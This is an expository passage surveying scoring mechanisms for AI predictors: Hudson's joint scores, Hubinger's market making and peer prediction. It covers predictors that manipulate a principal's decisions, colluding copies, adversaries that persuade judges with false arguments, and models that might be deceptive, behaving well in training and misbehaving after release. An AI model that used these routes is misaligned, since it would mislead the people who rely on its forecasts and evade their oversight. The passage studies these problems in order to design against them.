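Hudson's main theorem concerns *equilibria*, sets of reports from which no predictor can gain by changing only its own. For two predictors, the argument runs as follows:

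1. A predictor that expected less than zero could copy its rival's forecasts and get exactly zero. The joint scores add up to zero, so in equilibrium both predictors expect exactly zero.
2. Suppose someone makes an action look better than the best action really is, and the principal takes it. The other predictor can report the truth about that action without changing the choice, and so expects more than zero. If A claims 60% for action 2, for example, B gains 0.253 by reporting 25%. This contradicts step 1.
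3. Suppose someone makes the best action look worse than it is. The other predictor can report the truth about it, the principal takes it, and the honest predictor again expects more than zero.

So in equilibrium, the principal takes the best action and both predictors are honest about it. The theorem also holds for more than two predictors.

Hudson's 2025 version adds a medical example in which an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. The single forecast with the highest score is exactly 70%, which is just low enough that the patient gets no extra care. Asking one predictor for conditional forecasts does no better, because it can falsely claim that the risk with extra care is above 90%. Under the joint score, a rival that reports 20% gets the patient extra care.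 If the first predictor had claimed 95%, it would lose 1.125 points on average under the quadratic rule.

### When the principal averages the forecasts

A principal may be unwilling to ignore the less favourable of two conflicting forecasts. Hudson proves that with two predictors, averaging the forecasts for each action also works if the principal's preferences satisfy the *independence axiom*. Under this axiom, if the principal prefers one gamble to another, mixing both with the same third gamble does not reverse the preference. Anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies the axiom.

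Averaging can fail in a larger group because one honest predictor may not shift the averages enough to change the principal's decision. Suppose ten predictors all falsely report 1% for action 1 and 25% for action 2. Even if one of them switched to 100% and 0%, the averages would be 10.9% and 22.5%, and the principal would still take action 2. No predictor can gain by changing its report alone, so the false reports are an equilibrium. Hudson suggests that the honest predictors could act as a coalition, or that the principal could follow one predictor chosen at random. Hudson also sees little reason to use more than two predictors, since none of the other results needs more.

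### Is competition the only way?

According to Hudson's uniqueness theorem, only joint scores of this kind can reliably produce these incentives. Hudson's forum post *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* explains that the 2024 statement was too broad, because a designer could change how the score behaves only away from equilibrium. The altered score would not be zero-sum but would still lead to the right equilibrium. The 2025 version therefore also requires that, whichever action the principal takes, honesty about that action is strictly best. It also allows each predictor's score to include an extra term that depends only on the others' reports, so the scores need not add up to exactly zero.

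Hudson's inference that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident holds only for scores that treat all outcomes alike. Later in 2025, Boeken and colleagues proposed a utility payment with an accuracy bonus, which treats good and bad outcomes differently and works with a single predictor. The joint score's advantage is that the principal only has to say which forecast looks better and never has to turn an outcome into a payment.

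### Actions nobody takes

Under the theorem, a predictor has no incentive to lie about untaken actions, but hardly any incentive to be honest about them. Full honesty is one of many equilibria. A rival can exploit a very bad forecast by getting the principal to take the action, which limits how inaccurate the lies can be.

In the example, B could get action 2 taken by forecasting slightly more than 50% for it, which has an expected log score of about −0.693. B gains from this exaggeration if A's forecast for action 2 has a lower expected score. A's forecast is safe only between about 8% and 50%. Under the quadratic rule, the safe range is wider, from 0% to 50%. If action 2 really had a 45% chance, both ranges would shrink to about 40% to 50%, so forecasts for actions that are nearly the best must be nearly right to keep B from gaining by exaggerating.

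Hudson describes a rule that makes honesty strictly best for every action. If the predictors disagree about any actions, the principal takes one of those actions, so any lie might be tested. But if the predictors made even slight errors, they would disagree about every action, and the choice would be unrelated to the principal's preferences.

Randomising is more practical with competing predictors than with a single one. Chen and colleagues' method for a single predictor requires the principal to give every action some chance of being chosen, including terrible ones. Hudson shows that with competition, under mild conditions, the principal can randomise only among acceptable actions and still make honesty strictly best for each predictor. For example, a hospital could choose at random between two reasonable treatments and never perform a harmful operation. In equilibrium, each action also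 gets the probability that the principal would have given it with full knowledge. This is useful when developers train a model on the predicted outcomes of actions that it proposed but did not carry out.

### Searching through many actions

Conditional forecasts remove a predictor's influence only if the actions they are conditioned on are specific enough. Hudson's example is a diner who asks for forecasts about restaurants but not about dishes. A predictor could steer the diner to a cheap dish by forecasting a disappointing meal. Describing every action in full detail may produce a very long list, but the principal doesn't need a forecast for each action.

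Instead, the principal splits the list in half, asks what will happen if the search continues in each half, and chooses the better one. The principal then repeats this until one action is left, which takes ten comparisons for a list of 1,024 actions. The incentives can be checked by working backwards from the last comparison, which is between two single actions. The main theorem applies there, so the principal takes the better action. Predictors at the previous step can anticipate this, so an honest forecast for a pair describes the better action in it. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, back to the first split. The joint scores must add up to exactly zero here, because otherwise a predictor might prefer a longer or shorter search.

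The principal can even use just one comparison, by asking a predictor which action the search would select and then comparing that action with all the others as a group. Both methods require fewer questions but make each forecast harder, because the predictor has to work out what the principal will eventually choose. The principal also has to understand the answers, and Hudson concedes in the forum discussion that people have trouble comparing forecasts over ten or more outcomes.

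### The toy experiments

Hudson tested the joint score in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network determined the true probabilities. The principal had a randomly generated utility function, combined the forecasts optimistically, and chose an action by *softmax*, which gives every action some chance but favours those with higher expected utility.

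The models learned to predict outcomes with the logarithmic score. Hudson deliberately let the gradient run through the forecast's effect on the principal's choice, so that training would reward manipulation, and compared three arrangements:

- **No intervention.** The model received its ordinary score.
- **Exact competition.** The model competed with a copy of itself that gave identical forecasts, with a stop-gradient on the copy.
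- **Competition with dropout.** *Dropout* switches off random parts of a network. Hudson used it to get two different forecasts from one model, and updated the model on each forecast while holding the other fixed.

Without intervention, the model became the most accurate about whichever action the principal chose. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose and then fell sharply, at which point the principal's utility stopped improving. The manipulation reinforced itself, because the worse the model's forecast for an action was, the more the model gained by keeping the principal away from it. Under both forms of competition, both kinds of accuracy improved and utility kept rising. Hudson reports that the differences from the model without intervention were statistically significant.

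The second experiment started with a model that had already learned to manipulate. Hudson compared exact competition and competition with dropout against a stop-gradient at the principal's choice. Exact competition and the stop-gradient performed alike, while competition with dropout reduced manipulation faster and further and led to higher utility. Its advantage over the stop-gradient was statistically significant, but its advantage over exact competition was not. The 2024 paper suggested that dropout led the principal to try a wider range of actions. The 2025 version instead suggests that small disagreements gave the more accurate predictor an incentive to get its action chosen. Neither explanation has been tested separately.

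Exact competition matches the stop-gradient because of how the expected joint score is calculated. It is the sum, over all actions, of the action's probability times the difference between the model's score and the copy's. The copy's forecasts are identical to the model's, so every difference is zero. Shifting probability from one action to another therefore doesn't change the expected score, and only the accuracy part of the gradient remains.

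A developer who can insert a stop-gradient therefore gains little from exact competition. The joint score is meant for cases where the code has no place to insert one, such as when a model searches for the forecast with the highest expected score, or when a selection process keeps high-scoring models. The experiments did not include either case. The softmax rule also gave every action some chance of being chosen, which makes honesty easier to reward than in the main theorem. However, Hudson saw no major change when only actions with above-median utility could be chosen. Switching to the quadratic score, averaging forecasts, using more than two predictors and pretraining on historical data made no major difference either.

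Hudson regards the theorems as the main result because they concern models that pursue a score more deliberately than current ones do. Training such a model would still be difficult because its forecasts can't influence the outcomes in historical data. Hudson suggests adding artificial cases in which forecasts influence simple AI decision makers, but acknowledges that a model might learn to be honest only in cases like those.

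### Predictors that know different things

The theorems assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities, and the mechanism can fail when one doesn't. Suppose action 1 succeeds with probability 50% and action 2 with probability 25%. A knows this, but B knows nothing and reports 50% for both, and the principal averages the forecasts. If A is honest, the averages are 50% and 37.5%, so the principal takes action 1 and A's joint score is zero. If A instead reports 20% for action 1, the average for that action drops to 35% and the principal takes action 2. This halves the chance of success but raises A's expected joint score to 0.131. B's log score is −0.693 whatever happens, so subtracting it no longer cancels A's gain from a more predictable action.

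Making scores add up to zero across a whole market is therefore not enough. A commenter on Hudson's post made this point about *logical inductors*, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements by simulating a market. Traders compete for a fixed pool of wealth, but the richest trader with a particular piece of knowledge may have no equally informed rival. The commenter proposed giving each trader a duplicate with the same knowledge and making the pair's earnings add up to zero.

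Private information can also give predictors a reason to misreport their beliefs, even when both are competent. Suppose A has seen discouraging evidence about an action, and B has seen evidence that A lacks. If the principal takes the action anyway, B's forecast was probably favourable, so the action is probably better than A thought. A therefore does best to forecast the chance of success given that the principal takes the action, which may be higher than the chance A actually believes.

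Hudson spent much of the project looking for a rule that would reward predictors for reporting private information honestly, and now doubts that one exists. The post conjectures that predictors who repeatedly publish their forecasts could be made to converge on what they would believe if they pooled their knowledge. But a predictor might lie in an early round to mislead its rivals and profit from their mistakes later.

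A principal with two unequal predictors could instead divide the work between them. One would recommend an action and be rewarded according to the principal's utility, while the other would forecast the result of that action and be scored with an ordinary proper scoring rule. Neither would need to know what the other knows, but the principal would again have to measure utility.

### Copies and collusion

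Two copies of one model have the same knowledge, which makes them natural rivals. Hudson notes that scoring them against each other works if each copy follows *causal decision theory*, which counts only the effects that a choice causes. Such a copy treats its rival's forecast as fixed, although the two forecasts will be the same. If a copy instead expected its rival to match its forecast, it would calculate a joint score of zero for every possible forecast and have no reason to be honest. Hudson says nobody yet knows how to ensure that a model reasons causally and keeps doing so.

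Forecasters paid by the same principal may deliberately collude. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (2021) discusses experts who each receive a separate proper score. If they disagree at all, they can coordinate their reports to raise their total reward whatever happens. For example, suppose one expert believes an event has a 40% chance and another believes it has an 80% chance. If both report 60% instead, their combined quadratic score rises by 0.16 whether or not the event occurs. The paper constructs strictly proper payments that prevent this. One part of the payment makes a group's total reward depend only on its average report, and the other ensures that any change in that average lowers the total reward under at least one outcome.

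Two predictors can't raise their joint score, because it is always zero. With three predictors, two could collude at the expense of the third. The same pair would gain 0.08 between them, which is another reason to use only two predictors.

However, the fixed total doesn't penalize predictors for lying together. If both want the principal to take action 2 for some reason other than the score, they can both report 20% for action 1 and still score zero, as if they had been honest. The only incentive against lying is that either could gain 0.223 by breaking the agreement. A predictor that cared about future rounds might give up that gain to keep cooperating. For this reason, the commenter who discussed logical inductors thought that their traders would have to be myopic and unable to learn to cooperate.

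Another reader asked whether predictors might make the world *less* predictable to hurt their rivals. Hudson replied that this would hurt all of them equally and so cancel out. A harder question was about a predictor that bribes the favourite to leave an election and bets on the other candidate. Hudson agreed that the joint score rewards this, since only the briber's forecast improves, but said that by default a predictive model can only make predictions. That answer would not cover a model that could also send messages or spend money.

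### Competing over a published forecast

Hudson's forum post extends the joint score to forecasts without conditions, such as a forecast of the election result. One predictor publishes its forecast first. The second sees that forecast but does not reveal its own until the result is known, so only the first forecast can influence voters.

If the first predictor publishes 85%, the second reports the resulting 74.5%, and the first has an expected loss of 0.022 under the quadratic rule. If the first publishes 70%, both report the same number and its expected loss is zero, the lowest possible. A fixed point is therefore the best choice even for a predictor that takes full account of its influence. No ordinary proper score for a single predictor can guarantee this. Subtracting the rival's score leaves only the penalty for error. Boeken and colleagues instead estimate that penalty from repeated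 outcomes.

The competition doesn't favour a good fixed point over a bad one, so the first predictor could still publish a 90% chance of a bank run. Hudson calls the method a second-best solution and warns that the result could be disastrous.

The order of the reports also matters. Suppose both predictors report in secret, and the newspaper then publishes one forecast at random. If B reports a 10% chance of a bank run, A scores better on average by reporting 85% than by reporting 10%. When the newspaper publishes A's forecast, the chance of a run becomes 86.4%, and A gains 1.167. When it publishes B's, A loses 1.125. A gains 0.021 on average, so honest forecasts of 10% are no longer an equilibrium.

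### Many forecasters without a joint score

In ordinary markets, several forecasters influence the same events and each aims only for its own accuracy. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) studies this situation. In one example, navigation apps forecast travel times and drivers choose routes by those forecasts, so each app changes the data the others learn from.

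Two possible end states are a *performatively stable equilibrium* and a *Nash equilibrium*. In a performatively stable equilibrium, each forecaster has the best model for the data that all the models together produce, treating those data as fixed. In a Nash equilibrium, no forecaster can do better by changing its model, even after accounting for how the change would affect the data. As with a single predictor, the condition for a stable equilibrium omits the part of the gradient that comes from a model's influence on the data.

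Suppose two newspapers forecast the election and voters respond to the average of their forecasts. At the stable equilibrium both publish 70%. At the Nash equilibrium under the ordinary quadratic score, both publish about 75.5%, just as two equally weighted traders would. If the newspapers received joint quadratic scores instead, the gain from making the election more predictable would cancel out, and at the only Nash equilibrium both would publish 70%.

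Narang and colleagues extend Perdomo and colleagues' convergence condition for repeated retraining to several forecasters. Retraining leads to a unique stable equilibrium if a number ρ is below one, where ρ combines how strongly the data react with the shape of the losses, across all the forecasters. For the two newspapers, ρ is 0.3, the same as for a single newspaper. Nash equilibria are harder to find, and Narang and colleagues' algorithms reach them only under much more restrictive conditions. Later work, including *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps* (2025), still concentrates on stable equilibria.

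The condition on ρ applies to the group, so forecasters that would be stable alone can be unstable together. In the two-newspaper example, a rise of one percentage point in either forecast raises the candidate's chance by 0.15 points. If ten newspapers each had that much influence, their combined influence would be 1.5. A single newspaper's forecast would converge quickly if it retrained while the others kept theirs fixed, but if all ten retrained at once, each round would multiply their distance from 70% by 1.5.

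## Predicting a judge's final opinion while an adversary argues

The joint score needs an outcome, such as an election result, to settle which predictor was right. Many questions never produce one, such as whether a legal argument is sound or a moral judgement is correct. In *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger (2020) proposed using a human's opinion as the outcome instead. One model predicts what the human will conclude, while another looks for arguments that would change the prediction. The design is a variant of *debate*, a 2018 proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei in which two models argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner.

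### The training loop

In the simplest version, the question has a yes-or-no answer. The predictor is called M. Training on one question goes as follows:

1. M reads the question and any arguments so far, and reports pₜ, its forecast of the probability of "yes" that the judge will give at the end.
2. The adversary reads the same material and writes an argument. It may also ask M other questions.
3. The argument joins the transcript, and M makes a new forecast. This continues until M's forecasts stop changing or the rounds run out.
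4. The judge reads all the arguments and gives a final probability, p*.

Each model then receives a loss for every round t:

M's loss = −p* ln pₜ − (1 − p*) ln(1 − pₜ)

adversary's loss = −|pₜ − pₜ₊₁|

M's loss is the negative logarithmic score, averaged using the judge's final probability, p*, and it is lowest when pₜ = p*. The adversary does better the further M's next forecast is from its last one, in either direction. There is no next forecast after the final argument, so Hubinger suggests using p* instead or running M once more.

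Suppose the judge is an engineer deciding whether a program has a security flaw. The adversary first describes a test that the program failed, then points out that the test used an old version, and finally mentions a minor improvement to the code. The engineer ends up thinking there is a 40% chance that the program has a flaw.

| Round | M's forecast before the argument | M's forecast afterwards | M's loss | Adversary's loss |
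|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 85% | 0.754 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 85% | 45% | 1.203 | −0.40 |
| 2 | 45% | 40% (the judge's final view) | 0.678 | −0.05 |

A forecast of 40% would have given M its lowest possible loss in any round, 0.673. M's loss is highest in round 1, because its forecast relied on an argument that the adversary was about to refute. With more training on similar questions, M should learn to predict the refutation and stay near 40% when the adversary mentions the failed test, so the adversary would gain nothing by mentioning it.

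After training, the developers discard the adversary and use M alone. M's answer is then a forecast of what the judge would conclude after a discussion that never takes place. Hubinger extends the method to open-ended questions by having M assign a probability to every answer the judge could write.

### The market analogy

The name comes from prediction markets, where a *market maker* quotes prices at which others can trade. Suppose a "yes" share costs $0.60 and pays $1 if an event happens, while a "no" share costs $0.40 and pays $1 if it doesn't. Suppose also that a trader with a small budget can change the event's probability.

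If the trader can raise the probability of "yes" to 0.9, a "yes" share bought for $0.60 will pay $0.90 on average, an expected return of 0.30/0.60 = 50%. If the trader can lower it to 0.3, a "no" share bought for $0.40 will pay $0.70 on average, an expected return of 0.30/0.40 = 75%. If a "yes" share has price p and the trader can move the probability to q, the expected return is (q − p)/p when q is higher than p and (p − q)/(1 − p) when q is lower.

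A trader therefore profits from any action that moves the probability away from the price. If the price stays at 0.60, presumably nobody has such an action left. Hubinger infers that a stable price is roughly the probability after every available manipulation, including those nobody has yet carried out. In the training loop, M's forecast is the price and arguments are the manipulations, so a stable forecast should be the opinion the judge would hold after hearing every relevant argument. The adversary's loss is a simplified version of the trader's return that gives the two moves of 0.3 equal value, although the trader would prefer the downward one.

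### An outcome that training produces

The judge gives a final opinion only because the training procedure requires one, whereas an election takes place whether or not anyone forecasts it. M's forecast also helps to determine that opinion, because it affects which argument the adversary chooses, and the argument affects the judge. The judge's opinion then determines M's loss.

M could therefore benefit from influencing the judge, because its lowest possible loss is 0.673 when the judge ends at 40% but only 0.325 when the judge ends at 90%. If training gave M credit for its influence, M would learn to make forecasts that provoke arguments that leave the judge nearly certain. Hubinger recognises this danger and wants M to resemble a counterfactual oracle rather than Predict-O-Matic. The comparison is inexact, because the adversary reads every forecast during training. The design needs a predictor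 that takes the judge's final opinion as given, which a stop-gradient encourages.

Even a perfectly accurate M would be accurate only about the judge's opinion. The case for its forecasts is that whenever one differs from the judge's considered opinion, some argument would change the judge's mind. The adversary is rewarded for finding that argument, and M has a higher loss until it learns to anticipate it. Training ends when no argument can change M's forecast. This assumes that the adversary reveals what it knows, that the two models converge, and that good arguments eventually beat bad ones.

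### A patient adversary

Hubinger warns that an adversary optimizing for its total reward might release information in small pieces. An earlier proposal by Katja Grace had the same problem. She suggested paying an untrusted expert whenever the expert's information changes your mind, and Paul Christiano concluded that the expert would split the information into ever smaller parts to collect more payments.

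Under the adversary's loss above, revealing evidence in several steps helps the adversary only when the evidence is mixed. Moving M from 60% to 90% gains the adversary 0.30 whether it takes one step or ten. But suppose four facts will each move the judge by ten percentage points, up or down with equal probability, and M doesn't know which way. Revealing them one at a time gains 0.40, while revealing them together gains only the size of the net change, which averages 0.15 because opposing facts cancel out.

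A myopic adversary, which optimizes only for the current round, gains nothing by saving facts for later. Hubinger regards the need for such an adversary as an advantage over debate. Debaters have to plan within a debate but must not plan across debates, since a model that plans across them might behave well in training in order to misbehave after release. Checking a debater therefore requires finding out how far ahead it plans. In market making, any planning beyond the current round is a warning sign, and detecting whether it happens should be easier than measuring how far it extends.

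Hubinger proposes an extra loss term for this check, based on M's prediction of how the judge would assess the internal workings of both M and the adversary. Because M would help oversee itself, the check is least dependable when M is the model at fault. Hubinger concedes that nobody knows whether these methods would work.

### Whether the two models settle down

In the comments on Hubinger's post, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that training would reach the intended result. In his counterexample, the question is how many of a large number of flipped coins came up heads. M and the adversary can see all the coins, but the judge can look at only one per round. The judge estimates the total by adding the number of heads seen so far to half the number of unseen coins.

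Suppose there are 1,000 coins, 600 of them heads, and ten rounds. If the adversary reveals a random coin each round, the judge will probably see six heads and four tails and estimate that there are 501 heads, so M should forecast 501 even though it has access to the true number, 600. The adversary earns about half a coin of movement each round because M cannot predict which coin comes next.

More rounds might not help. If there were time to reveal every coin, M could report 600 from the beginning, but the adversary would then earn nothing. Shah pointed out that the adversary could do better by choosing at random whether to reveal a coin or stay silent. M could no longer predict what the judge would see, so its forecasts would keep changing.

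Hubinger replied that such an adversary isn't myopic in the required sense. Silence is rewarded only because M has been trained against an adversary that is sometimes silent, and a properly myopic adversary would take M as it is and choose the best argument against it. This answers the objection that the adversary has an incentive to randomise. But if M reports 600 whatever the adversary says, it gets zero reward whether it argues or stays silent, so the adversary has no incentive to keep revealing coins either. If it stopped, the judge would no longer reach 600 and M's forecast would have to change. Shah guessed that training would not converge to the truth even with unlimited data, but he thought that convergence could be proved for debate because debate is zero-sum. He considered writing code to test the coin example, but the discussion contains no results.

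The market analogy has a similar gap, because a stable price reflects every manipulation only if traders can carry out all of them. Suppose the adversary has time for only one argument, and can move the judge's opinion to either 90% or 30%. If it chooses each with equal probability, M's best forecast is 60%, and the adversary earns 0.30 either way. The forecast is stable, even though the judge's opinion is never 60%.

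### Arguments that persuade without being true

Another commenter, Ofer, described an adversary whose first argument persuades the judge to believe something false and to stop reading. M would learn to predict that false belief, and its forecast would be accurate and stable. In Shah's less extreme example, the adversary tells the judge that two numbers picked at random from a list of 100 were 20 and 30, so the whole list must sum to about 2,500. In fact, the adversary picked two of the largest numbers, and the list sums to about 1,000.

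Hubinger answers that a misleading argument stops earning reward once M predicts that a later argument will expose it, as in the security example. This works only if a refutation exists, fits into the remaining rounds and convinces the judge. To make refutations easier, he would attach to each argument a saved copy of the adversary that wrote it. The adversary in later rounds could question this copy or inspect its internal workings. If it exposed a lie, it would change M's forecast a lot and so receive a large reward.

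He also argues that market making should come closer to a judge's considered opinion than debate does, because it tests every persuasive argument rather than just the best case for each of two answers. He does not hold this view strongly, and he accepts that some false arguments may remain more convincing to people than any true one.

Some questions would take a judge too long to settle. One commenter compared this to asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea, which people still dispute centuries later. If training included only questions that judges settle quickly, M would have to extrapolate to the others. Hubinger said that nobody knows enough about neural networks to predict what M would do then, and that the simplest models consistent with the training data might well be deceptive.

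### Arguments that cite the predictor

Shah's other main objection was that market making requires more of the judge than debate does. Suppose the question is the sum of 1,024 numbers and the judge can add only two at a time. In debate, one side can claim a total for each half of the list. The opponent challenges a false total, the debate moves to that half, and the two sides repeat this until they reach numbers the judge can check, which takes ten steps. In market making, the judge has no reason to trust a claim about half the list, so the adversary would need about a thousand arguments.

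Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite M's own forecasts. Suppose the task is to sum the list 3, 5, 8, 4, and the judge accepts only two kinds of argument. One is that the sum of a single number is that number. The other is that M predicts certain totals for the two halves of a list, and those totals add up to the answer. M must get single numbers right, because otherwise the adversary would correct it and earn a reward. For the same reason, M must then forecast 8 and 12 for the pairs, and 20 for the whole list. If M forecast 21, the adversary could move the forecast to 20 by citing M's answers for the pairs. The adversary therefore needs only one argument for a list of any length.

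The proof works because each argument relies on answers about shorter lists. Shah pointed out that other arguments can be circular. The adversary could defend the false claim that 8 − 5 = 2 by citing M's prediction that 2 + 5 = 8, and defend that prediction by citing M's answer to 8 − 5. Each step is valid algebra, so a judge who couldn't check either calculation directly would accept both. In a debate, the opponent could point out the circularity if the loop was short enough to appear in the transcript.

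Hubinger said that, for any question a computer can answer, a judge could in theory insist on arguments that lead to simpler questions. Shah doubted that people could do this in practice, particularly with questions outside arithmetic, because it is often unclear which of two such questions is simpler. Another commenter suggested that correct answers would spread from easy questions to harder ones during training, because a direct calculation is more convincing than a roundabout one. Shah accepted that some argument might usually break the circular reasoning, and both he and Hubinger wanted experiments.

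Small mistakes could also accumulate. The sum of 1,024 numbers depends on 1,023 additions. If M independently got each addition right 99% of the time and nothing corrected its errors, the chance that all were right would be about one in 29,000. The correct total would then often conflict with M's other answers, and training might not reward it.

### How far beyond the judge?

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) compares the two designs by the hardest problems they can solve, using complexity classes, the categories into which computer scientists sort problems. The judge is a computer that can do any calculation whose time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. A design "accesses" a class if the judge has some strategy under which every optimal model answers all problems in the class correctly.

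| Design | Class accessed | What the class contains |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | PSPACE | Problems solvable with memory that grows as a power of the question's length |
| Market making | EXP | Problems solvable in time that grows exponentially with some power of the length |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | Problems whose solutions a computer can check in such exponential time |
| Market making with pointers | R | Every yes-or-no problem that a program can always settle in finite time |

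*Pointers* are references that let the judge handle texts too long to read. The proofs for market making break a huge calculation into questions about single steps. The judge checks each step against M's answers about earlier steps, as in the list of numbers.

These results are lower bounds, so debate may be capable of more than the table shows. Hubinger's follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, proved that *amplification*, another design in which a human consults a model while answering questions, also reaches EXP without pointers. That removed one apparent advantage of market making.

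The assumptions also differ. The debate result assumes that both debaters play perfectly, so each exposes any false step by the other. The market-making results assume that M is optimal, so no argument the judge would accept can move its forecasts. They also assume that the judge relies on M's answers to smaller questions, not all of which it can check directly. The proofs use M's optimality to show that these answers are correct, starting with the questions the judge can check. Shah accepted that market making could solve any computable problem under these conditions, but objected that training might never produce them.

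A commenter on the complexity post raised a broader objection. If no physical machine can solve problems this hard, nobody can build the optimal models that the proofs describe, and the proofs don't establish whether weaker models are safe. Shah thought the proofs were still useful, just as a convergence proof for a learning algorithm is useful even when its assumptions don't hold exactly. On that view, the proofs show that the design has a sensible goal, but not that training gets near it.

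### Language models in both roles

*Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024) used openly available language models as M and the adversary in a small demonstration. It left out the reinforcement learning and parameter updates, so neither model learned from its losses.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, ran a larger test, also without training. One copy of a language model gave a claim, its reasoning and a probability. Another copy wrote a single sentence meant to raise or lower that probability as much as possible. The first copy then judged the question again. The process stopped after ten judgements, or earlier if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. The researchers compared the accuracy of the first and final judgements.

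They tested 16 models on questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), everyday moral dilemmas (Scruples), general knowledge (CommonsenseQA 2.0), and basic moral intuitions and fairness (two parts of ETHICS). The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model family | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, intuitions | ETHICS, fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
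| GPT (5 models) | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3 (7 models) | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.1 | +10.0 |
| Llama 3 (4 models) | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

Results varied widely around the averages. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set, by up to 3.5 points, while the largest gain was 20.1 points. Llama's gain on TruthfulQA comes mostly from its 70-billion-parameter model, which improved by 17 points, while the other three Llama models improved by an average of one point. Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to eight points higher than with debate, but they do not give model-by-model figures for this, as they do for the main comparison. They add that debate produced larger relative gains in some configurations.

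The experiment lacks the central feature of Hubinger's proposal, because M doesn't predict anyone's opinion. There is no human judge, and M's own last answer is the final judgement. The adversary was instructed not to make up information, and Gho and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test deceptive arguments. The comparison with a single first answer also cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of extra time to reconsider. The stability test is loose, since successive forecasts of 45%, 55% and 65% would pass it while the answer changed from no to yes. The results suggest that criticism often helps a model correct itself, particularly in the Qwen3 family, but they provide no evidence about whether Hubinger's losses would teach M to predict a person's considered judgement.

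### Paying for improvement instead of movement

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) starts with a buyer who has to decide what information is worth. Suppose the buyer thinks an event has a 10% chance, and a seller knows one fact that would raise this to 40% and another that would then lower it to 20%. Under the logarithmic score, a buyer who sees only the first fact values it at 0.311, the improvement in expected score from moving to 40%. A buyer who sees both facts values them together at only 0.044. The seller therefore withholds the second fact, even though the buyer inspects everything on offer before paying.

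Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's Recursive Inspection Protocol lets a buyer's AI assistant buy information about whether an offer is worth buying, then information about that information, down to a fixed depth. The buyer keeps everything bought along the way for the final decision. They prove that a buyer who doesn't yet know what sellers will offer can expect to do at least as well with this protocol as with any other that bases each decision only on the offers for that decision, the offers for earlier decisions and the information already bought. They have also built a working server for such a market.

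The protocol assumes that sellers can supply information easily, but this is not true when a model has to generate it during training. For training they propose a separate "marginal value mechanism", which generalises market making beyond yes-or-no forecasts. Copies of a model take turns adding information until none expects to increase its reward by adding more. After each contribution, the procedure records what the human would decide. At the end, the human uses everything revealed to estimate how much each contribution improved the decision. The copy that made the contribution receives that estimate, minus any cost, as its reward.

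The security example shows how this differs from Hubinger's rule. Suppose the engineer's opinion had moved in the same way as M's forecasts, from 60% to 85%, 45% and then 40%, and that arguments carried no penalty. Hubinger's rule gives the adversary 0.25 for describing the misleading test. With the logarithmic score, the marginal value mechanism gives −0.449 for the same argument, because the argument moved the engineer away from the final opinion. The mechanism gives 0.525 for the correction.

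Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show that in equilibrium only the first copy contributes. It offers whichever information looks most valuable on its own among the options that no later copy could profitably undermine, which may not be the best information. In their example, a true statement would lead the human to the better of two choices, but an easy objection would reverse the decision, and the effort of answering it would be 100 times the value of the better choice, so the first copy never makes the true statement. They hope to prove a limit on such losses based on how hard the right answer is to defend.

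## Rewarding answers that help predict other models' answers

*Peer prediction* scores each report by how well it helps to predict other reporters' answers, so nobody needs to know the correct answer. The other reporters' answers take the place of a missing outcome, as a judge's opinion does in market making. Economists designed peer prediction for product reviews and grant panels, and researchers have recently used it to evaluate and train language models.

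### Scoring one reviewer against another

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, set out the classical version. Suppose a research proposal is equally likely to be good or bad. Two reviewers each form an impression of it, "high" or "low", which is right 80% of the time. The principal scores the first reviewer as follows:

1. The first reviewer reports "high".
2. The principal infers that the proposal has an 80% chance of being good. The second reviewer therefore has a 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% chance of reporting "high".
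3. The second reviewer reports, and the first receives the forecast's log score, which is ln 0.68 = −0.386 if the reports match and ln 0.32 = −1.139 if they don't.

A reviewer with a "high" impression expects a score of 0.68 × (−0.386) + 0.32 × (−1.139) = −0.627 from reporting "high". Reporting "low" would lead the principal to forecast only a 32% chance of "high", and the expected score would fall to −0.898. The reviewer's report determines which forecast is scored, and under a proper scoring rule the forecast the reviewer believes has the highest expected score.

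Simply paying raters for agreement would also reward honesty in this symmetrical case, but it fails when one answer is much more common. In Miller and colleagues' example, 85% of raters like a good product and 45% like a bad one. A rater who dislikes the product still expects a 54% chance that the next rater will like it, so lying would earn more under a payment for agreement. Under the logarithmic rule, honesty has a higher expected score (−0.69) than lying (−0.75).

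Honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium here, provided different impressions lead to different forecasts of the other report. The principal also has to know how common good proposals are and how reliable the reviewers are.

### When everyone says "high"

The reviewers could instead always report "high" without reading the proposal. Their reports would always match, so each would score −0.386, which is better than the −0.627 they expect from honesty. This is also an equilibrium, because a reviewer who switched to "low" would score −1.139. In a third equilibrium, both reviewers report the opposite of their impressions and expect −0.627, as with honesty.

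If there are at least three reviewers, Miller and colleagues' payments can be made to sum to zero by subtracting from each reviewer's score another reviewer's score that the first can't affect. The average payment is then zero whether the reviewers are honest or always say "high". As a group, they no longer gain by agreeing on an uninformative answer, but they don't earn more by being honest either.

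### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed the need for the principal to know the reviewers' prior beliefs. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how common each answer will be. The score has two parts:

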